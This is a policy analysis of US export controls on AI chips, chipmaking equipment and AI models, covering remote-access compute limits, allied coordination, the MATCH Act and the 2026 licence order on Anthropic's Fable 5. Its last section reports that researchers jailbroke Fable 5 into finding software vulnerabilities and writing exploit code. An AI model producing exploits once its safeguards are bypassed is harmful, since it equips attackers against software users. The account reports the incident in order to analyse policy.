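On 760 chips, DeepSeek's training run for V3 would take about 2.6 times as long as it did on 2,000 or so H800s, all else equal. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model like V3 slowly, but far fewer than current frontier models are trained on. Unless BIS lowers the limit, it will also allow more capable models each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 760 chips will do in late 2027 what 7,600 can do now.

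An operator could stay under a limit on single data centres by spreading a customer's work over several. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Sites without such links count separately. This makes the rule stricter on training, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact, than on running finished models, which a company can do at many independent sites. That is a reasonable choice if the aim is to prevent new dangerous models, but it does less to limit how widely a Chinese company can deploy a model it already has.

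The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. The requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, although their suppliers must report the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one. The rule protects against diversion but also favours American business.

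Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or advertisements to show a user. Chinese internet companies run these at very large scale, and they are not the kind of AI that the controls are meant to stop. The exemption depends on what the computing is used for, whereas the rest of the rule depends on where the tenant's parent company has its headquarters. The exemption is also harder to check, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so an operator has to know what its tenant is running. A safety regime would need the same information about every large tenant, including American ones, but the rule does not address the safety of the models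 that anyone trains.

In the same document BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### Objections and enforcement

Industry's strongest complaint is about how BIS treats earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators had two written opinions from BIS supporting them when they signed those contracts, so they have some reason to feel misled. The firm also expects disputes over the 12,000,000 limit and over how to decide which sites are linked, and suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so some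 operators may have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

BIS probably doesn't have enough staff to enforce all this. It already has to track physical chips, which can be slow work. One company, Megaspeed, occupied investigators from 2024 to late 2026. Now BIS must also process licences for five more countries and judge facts that nobody can see from outside a building, such as who ultimately owns a tenant, how many chips the tenant can use at once, and whether two sites work as one. It will depend on operators to find out these facts and report them honestly. Large cloud companies with American business to lose will probably comply. The rule is weakest against a small firm set up to serve a single hidden customer, because the duty to get a licence depends on what the seller knows.

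### Congress after the Huang affair

In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with the White House's support, that removed the GAIN AI Act, a chip-export measure, from the annual defence bill. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Two sources told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained spy, and Reuters could not verify the accusations itself. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia had rehired him by the time he testified to the Senate in early December. He told senators he had continued the affair after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. He also said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer".

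That last point is plausible and supports tracking chips after sale, but many lawmakers had stopped trusting the person making it. The House's final version of the defence bill now includes three export-control bills, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the criticism of Huang with winning over lawmakers. The bills had been in preparation for months, and Wiley calls the remote-access rule "long-awaited", so the affair probably affected the timing of the new controls more than their content.

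The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales as a rule, but it can change its policy at any time, as it did with the H200. The act would remove that discretion during the ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment and allied suppliers.

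None of these was law on 9 December 2026. The House had passed an earlier version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The final text is dated 8 December, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. President Trump still had to sign it, and earlier in the year he had said he would sign nothing until Congress sent him an unrelated bill on voter identification.

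### How a chip could show where it is

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including audits at the buyer's site and mechanisms built into the chip's hardware or software. The department would have a year after the act became law to require one.

One built-in method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be no more than

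$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within five milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. The nearest large part of China to Singapore, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China.

A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is congested. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its approved site, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China. It is most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. It would also have made the alleged trick with replica servers much harder, because a non-working copy lacks the key needed to reply.

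It would still miss some chips. Those sold before the requirement takes effect may lack the mechanism. Others may be switched off or cut off from outside networks, and someone has to investigate each chip that doesn't respond. The scheme also depends on keeping the key inside the chip, because any device with a copy could respond in the chip's place.

The "periodic" audits that the March text calls for have a simpler flaw. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She says she has no legal training, but her suggestion of random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, is sensible. She also thinks a year is too long to wait when AI is moving this fast.

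Even a perfect location check would not catch a developer in China renting a chip that stays in an approved data centre in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS clear authority to require licences for remote access. It is not among the three bills that The Business Times lists in the defence package. Without the Act, the limit on rented chips depends on a BIS rule, which this administration or the next could drop as easily as the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped.

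## Getting allies to apply the same restrictions

The United States designs most of the world's AI chips, but it relies on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to make the chips and much of the chipmaking equipment. If American firms stop selling a product to China but allied firms keep selling it, the restriction has little effect on China and American firms lose customers. Since 1949 Washington has tried several ways to get its allies to restrict the same goods, from a committee in which every member had a veto to laws that bind foreign companies directly.

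### What the allies make

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare.

| Product | Main makers | Can China replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No |
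| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | Not for advanced chips |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Largely, but not quickly |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Not in the quantity it needs |
| Manufacture of leading-edge chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Only a generation or more behind |

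According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although they may be slower and China could not quickly build enough of them. China has no comparable lithography machines. ChinaTalk thinks advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if the ASML machines in its factories stopped working.

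Lithography is so hard to replace because of the light it uses. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$k \times \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the factory's process and is about 0.3 in a good one. An immersion DUV machine, which puts water between the lens and the silicon, has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so it prints features of about 43 nanometres. An EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

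A factory without EUV machines can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds errors, so the chips cost more and a larger share of them fail. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. Denying China EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips expensive to produce there, but only controls on the older DUV machines could make production nearly impossible.

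Allied toolmakers depend on American parts. ASML, for example, gets its light sources from Cymer, a California company it owns. This lets the US government apply the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines as well as to Taiwanese chips, but for years the government preferred to negotiate.

### CoCom and the submarine propellers

In 1949 the United States and its western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, was not based on a treaty, and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

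CoCom kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Every member had to agree before a product was added to a list, and again before any member could sell a listed product. One reluctant member could therefore keep a product off the lists, which tended to cover only what the least willing government would accept. But once a product was listed, a single objection, often American, could stop another member from selling it.

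CoCom's unanimity rule could not stop a member from abandoning restrictions it had agreed to. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted tighter restrictions on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China, and in 1957 it announced that it would no longer apply the extra restrictions. Most other members soon did the same.

Under CoCom, each government policed its own exporters. The best-known failure of this system occurred between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The machines were on CoCom's control lists and could cut the complex surfaces of quiet submarine propellers. The companies got them past the authorities by describing them as simpler models.

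A Japanese trader who had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only in 1987, after sustained American pressure. A Japanese court later fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000) for its part in a sale worth about $17 million. Two of its managers received suspended sentences.

The American response was much harsher. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and excluded their parent companies from most US government contracts. Toshiba's chairman and president had already resigned. The threat to Toshiba's American business led Japan to raise its penalties for illegal exports and hire more people to review licences, which its membership of CoCom had not led it to do.

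Other facts about the case make the punishment look less admirable. Norwegian investigators found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines, but Congress did not punish them. Soviet submarines had also begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is unclear how much damage the sale did. And the licensing system didn't detect the fraud, which came to light because one man wrote a letter.

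CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has common lists of controlled goods but gives members no veto over each other's sales. Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists. The United States therefore had to negotiate controls on chipmaking equipment separately with the few countries that make it.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence expire in 2019 before ASML had delivered the machine. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This was about as easy as allied coordination gets, because no other company made EUV machines and could take the sale.

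It was harder to get allies to restrict other chipmaking equipment. The US rules of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but never published its text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, these include tools for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September.

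Chinese factories used the months in between to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Some of this growth came from old orders that ASML could fill because other customers had postponed theirs, but buyers who knew a ban was coming also had a strong reason to buy early. A machine delivered in 2023 can make chips for many years, so a stock of tools stays useful longer than a stock of AI chips.

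The Dutch rule also left out some older immersion machines. It set its limit by overlay, which is how precisely a machine aligns one exposure with the previous one. Overlay matters when a factory exposes a layer several times. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over exports of two ASML models that fell just outside the limit, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took that decision back from Washington by starting to license those models itself.

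Controls that depend on the buyer's identity are easy to evade. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that Beijing gets around them by "using front companies".

Servicing may be the most important gap. American firms cannot maintain tools in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, including tools they could no longer sell there. According to ChinaTalk, both companies station engineers at the factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year without this support.

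That seems too optimistic from Washington's point of view. Most of the engineers are Chinese people hired locally, who would still be in China if their employers left. The factories would have more trouble getting parts. A DUV machine's laser has to be replaced regularly, and the main suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of other parts are already common. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how long the machines would last.

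The allied companies stood to lose a lot of sales. China provided around 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 and nearly a third of ASML's in 2025. ASML expects about 20% in 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Demand for AI chips has made that loss easier to bear. ASML's profit rose from €2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even as China's share of its business shrank.

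### The MATCH Act

Congress wants to close these gaps by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline to adopt American restrictions. If they missed it, the United States would apply the restrictions without their consent.

The *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives in the spring, gives officials 60 days to list the equipment they want to restrict. Equipment qualifies if no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume on the day the act becomes law. All immersion DUV machines go on the list, whatever their overlay accuracy. The test for comparable products is sensible because it directs the pressure on allies at tools that China cannot replace. Its weakness is the fixed date, since a tool would stay on the list even if China learned to make it a year later.

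Allies would have 150 days to stop selling listed equipment to China, and to stop supplying or servicing its advanced factories. The bill exempts plants in China that foreign companies already own, which protects South Korean firms such as Samsung. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a maximum of 240 days. That is slightly longer than the delay in 2023 that gave Chinese factories time to stock up, a risk the bill mentions.

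If an ally missed the deadline, the United States could claim authority over the ally's machines directly, even if the only basis were a single chip in the machine that was probably designed with American software. Or it could forbid the use of American components in machines bound for China. Once an ally adopted equivalent controls, the United States could lift its own, but it would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

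The House version of the act would have expired after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as "almost immutable". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that Congress softened the act before including it in the defence bill of December 2026 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He says the bill would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now export to China, and would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to chips, which would give November's rule a firmer basis.

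The Dutch government and parliament have both objected. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, close to ASML's annual sales there. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to argue that the United States would undermine the advantage it wants to protect. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

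These objections are mainly about who decides. The Dutch already restrict ASML and have not argued that China should have EUV machines. ASML's own objection is about effectiveness. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. But China is pursuing that goal anyway, and has told its chipmakers to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to The Next Web. Dassen's argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already good, and weakest for lithography.

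China could also punish companies such as ASML for complying with American rules, since doing so could break Chinese ones. In April 2026, the Chinese government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, as the state media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains.

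Governments have defied Washington over this kind of law before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to go better, because it follows years of negotiation and because Europeans regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. It adds that the allies have tolerated worse, such as threats to annex Greenland and the loss of access to Anthropic's Fable model. Even if ChinaTalk is right, each such dispute gives the allies another reason to reduce their dependence on the United States.

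### The AI Diffusion Rule

The equipment controls required agreement with a few suppliers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead sorted every country by how many AI chips it could buy. Chatham House calls the rule the fullest expression of the idea that chips are a chokepoint.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
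| 2 | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A national cap for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licences normally refused |

The cap for a country in the second tier was a combined TPP of 790 million over three years:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000 \text{ H100s.}$$

A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without the chips counting against its country's cap, an exemption that protected universities and ordinary businesses. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its cap.

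Operators of large data centres could avoid the national caps by becoming verified end users, which required meeting American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff screening. A verified company headquartered in a first-tier country could build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A verified company headquartered in a second-tier country could buy up to about 320,000 H100s for each country by the end of 2027.

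The rule came closer than any other US chip control to making access depend on the buyer's conduct. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it offered chips to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these conditions protected chips from diversion and model weights from theft. They did not require verified operators to test the models their customers trained, and American companies could buy chips at home without meeting any such standard.

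The caps would not have stopped countries from training dangerous models either. A country with 50,000 H100s would have about 25 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule was better suited to keeping the largest training runs in the United States and a few allied countries, where the American government could monitor or negotiate about them.

Industry and many of the countries in the second tier protested. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and 17 in the second, even though the EU is a single market. Poland, a close military ally of the United States, was in the same tier as countries that were not US allies. Nvidia argued that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, though Huawei could not make enough chips at the time to meet demand in China.

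On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement came in a press release that also promised a replacement, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post. The original rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

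BIS still kept one useful part of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips continues to apply to shipments to any country. The same November rule added licence requirements for Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, so Washington was again ranking countries by how much it trusted them, though with a shorter list.

### Deals, packages and declarations

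Without the tiers, the administration could bargain with each country separately. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, had suggested that new restrictions might give Washington leverage in trade talks.

The largest deals have been in the Gulf. In May 2025, while visiting Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power. Under a preliminary agreement reported at the time, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If those chips are about two and a half times as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would be 25 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap.

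Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. Each approval allows nearly twice as much computing power as the old cap for a whole country.

Inducements can persuade companies to cut ties with China. Before these deals, G42 removed Huawei equipment and gave up investments in China to work with American companies, including Microsoft, which then invested $1.5 billion in it. Access to the best chips was worth more to G42 than its Chinese business. The deals also carry a risk, because the United States has helped to build some of the world's largest data centres in countries whose interests may change, and it cannot easily take the chips back. It can stop supplying new ones, which gives it leverage as long as the old ones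 become outdated quickly.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, offers a similar inducement to many more countries. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government gives those it selects financing and diplomatic support. Its main purpose is to spread American technology before Chinese companies can offer a substitute. A customer that buys a whole package depends on American suppliers for more than chips, which addresses the objection that a buyer of Nvidia chips can still run Chinese models on them. But because the programme is meant to promote exports, it isn't designed for judging whether a customer needs fewer of them.

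Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a new CoCom, though it is much weaker. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. In their declaration, members promise to cooperate on the supply chain, from minerals to data centres, and on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration is not binding, has no common control list and gives members no veto over each other's sales. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined an American chip pact, apparently Pax Silica, but still refused the restriction that Washington most wanted. Sjoerdsma was in Washington at the time to lobby against the MATCH Act.

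### Why allies comply, and when threats work

An ally that restricts sales to China bears most of the cost but shares the benefit with every country that wants China's AI to develop more slowly. A competitor may also take the business. If the Netherlands stops selling immersion lithography machines and Japan does not, Nikon gains a customer and China still gets machines, although fewer and less advanced ones. South Korea faces a similar temptation to keep selling memory chips, because a Korean firm that holds back could lose sales to other memory makers.

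Allies that apply the same restrictions avoid helping to arm a country that may threaten them, which matters more to Japan than to the Netherlands. Their companies also keep access to American parts and customers. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls. A common deadline like the one in the MATCH Act also gives each ally some assurance that the others will not undercut it, since the United States would impose the same restrictions on any country that held out.

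Suppose ASML considered only its sales. By complying it would give up about 20% of them. If it refused and Washington cut it off from American parts, it could lose nearly all of them, at least until it found replacements. Refusal would pay only if

$$p \times 100\% < 20\%,$$

where *p* is the chance that Washington carries out the threat. A threat that the company believes has more than a one in five chance of being carried out should therefore be enough.

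However, Washington would hurt itself badly by cutting ASML off. TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, so the punishment would soon hurt the American companies the policy is meant to help. ASML could therefore reasonably put *p* well below one in five. The MATCH Act's alternative, withholding American parts only from machines bound for China, would be much easier to carry out because TSMC would still get its machines. Similarly, the threat to Toshiba was credible because Americans could buy televisions and laptops elsewhere.

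Threats work best when they are narrow, the ally already accepts the aim, and China has no other supplier. Lithography meets all three conditions. The pipeline order failed because European governments rejected its purpose and were willing to protect their companies from it.

Threats to cut off American parts become weaker with use, because they give foreign companies a reason to design those parts out. When the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began to market satellites without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. ASML would need many years to replace Cymer's light sources, so the United States can probably use the threat of withholding them for now, but it would be unwise to count on it in the 2030s.

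Inducements are better for getting help that Washington cannot compel, such as customs searches for smuggled chips or intelligence from security services. Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed went slowly partly because American agencies gave it little help, although the United States had more interest in the result. But inducements work only as far as allies trust Washington to keep its promises. Countries in the first tier of the Diffusion Rule kept their special status for four months. Washington has also asked the Dutch to stop servicing old machines in China while licensing hundreds of thousands of H200s for sale there, which makes the request look more like commercial rivalry than a shared sacrifice.

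Chatham House argues that such reversals are one reason for the growth of sovereign AI projects, in which countries build systems they can control themselves. Britain reacted similarly when Congress excluded it from atomic research in 1946. More independent developers would make non-proliferation harder, since each would need its own safeguards and could leak what it learned.

The same dependence could give the allies influence over American AI. The Dutch government could in principle make exports of EUV machines conditional on safety tests for models trained on the resulting chips, and Taiwan could do the same with the chips themselves. Either condition would affect American developers, unlike Washington's export controls on chips. But it would also invite severe retaliation, and Taiwan in particular relies on the United States for its defence, so the allies are unlikely to try this alone.

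## Export controls on AI models

The United States has twice used export law to restrict AI models rather than the chips that train them. In January 2025 BIS put model weights on its control list, but it never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, and lifted the order 18 days later.

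### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number, created 4E091 for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The number covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's ability. It saw no point in controlling smaller models, because copies were already stored in data centres around the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

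An H100 chip working at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A run of that size on 30,000 of them would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{30{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 8.3 \text{ million seconds} \approx 96 \text{ days.}$$

On the 760 chips that a Chinese company can still rent in one data centre, it would take about ten years.

Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally have refused it except for the United States' 18 closest allies. American and allied companies could store weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. It exempted the foreign staff of American and allied companies, and it left customers everywhere free to use the models over the internet, which does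 not give them the weights. Someone who steals the weights can copy them instantly and remove the safeguards.

BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that, for now, their value to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risk. Closed models no more capable than the best open-weight one were exempt too, since nobody needs to steal what is free. The threshold was therefore

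$$\max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

where C<sub>open</sub> is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one.

A Chinese company could thus have freed American models from the control by publishing a strong model of its own. BIS defined capability as aggregate performance on widely used benchmarks. Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than on such benchmarks, so a closed model could have become exempt while still well ahead in one of the abilities that worried BIS most.

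The threshold could rise but never fall below 10<sup>26</sup>, so more capable models would have slipped under it as algorithms improved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced these controls. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS formally removed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### A voluntary test and a compulsory letter

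On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for testing AI models before release. Developers may give the government access to their models up to 30 days before public launch and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026). David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, made sure the scheme contained no licensing, Axios' *Scoop* reports.

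A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to fix vulnerabilities.

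Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. He required a licence for exports of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). US export rules define a foreign person as any foreign organisation or anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The order therefore applied to foreign visitors and workers inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

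The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

### Why the government acted

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

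Officials gave a broader explanation. One told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

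*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and was a weak reason for withdrawing the model. The worry that government systems were unprepared was a stronger reason. Officials knew what the underlying model could do, and within three days of launch someone had found a gap in the safeguards that kept the public from using those capabilities. A worse gap was possible, but that was equally true before the launch, when the US government had helped test the safeguards.

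### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. He cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but calls the use of these powers against every foreigner unprecedented.

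The larger problem was BIS's long-standing advice that using software over a network is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on foreigners inside the United States. That rule applies when someone releases technology or source code to them, but a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers are enough to copy its abilities through distillation, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. The essay finds this legally unconvincing, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule does not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export. Distillation is a better policy reason than the jailbreak for considering a user's country, because Chinese laboratories have the chips and staff to exploit it. But an order against distillation would have needed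 to cover Anthropic's other leading models.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The November rule on rented chips avoids this question by controlling the chips themselves.

### Partial release and reversal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could name its users.

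Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff to work with the testers and computing power for their research.

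### A safety problem and a rule about nationality

The letter restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, but a jailbreak works the same way whatever the user's nationality. An American criminal could have kept using the model under the letter, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic working to fix its safeguards would have lost access. The restriction reached every customer who might use a jailbreak only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and so shut the model down for all of them.

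BIS had chosen differently in 2025 on almost every point:

| | Classification 4E091 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Transfer of the weights | Transfer of the model or use by any foreign person |
| Models | Closed models above a compute threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Developer's foreign staff | Exempt at American and allied companies | Included; exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
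| Close allies | Largely exempt, with security conditions | Included |
| Form | Published rule, open to comment | Private letter to one company |
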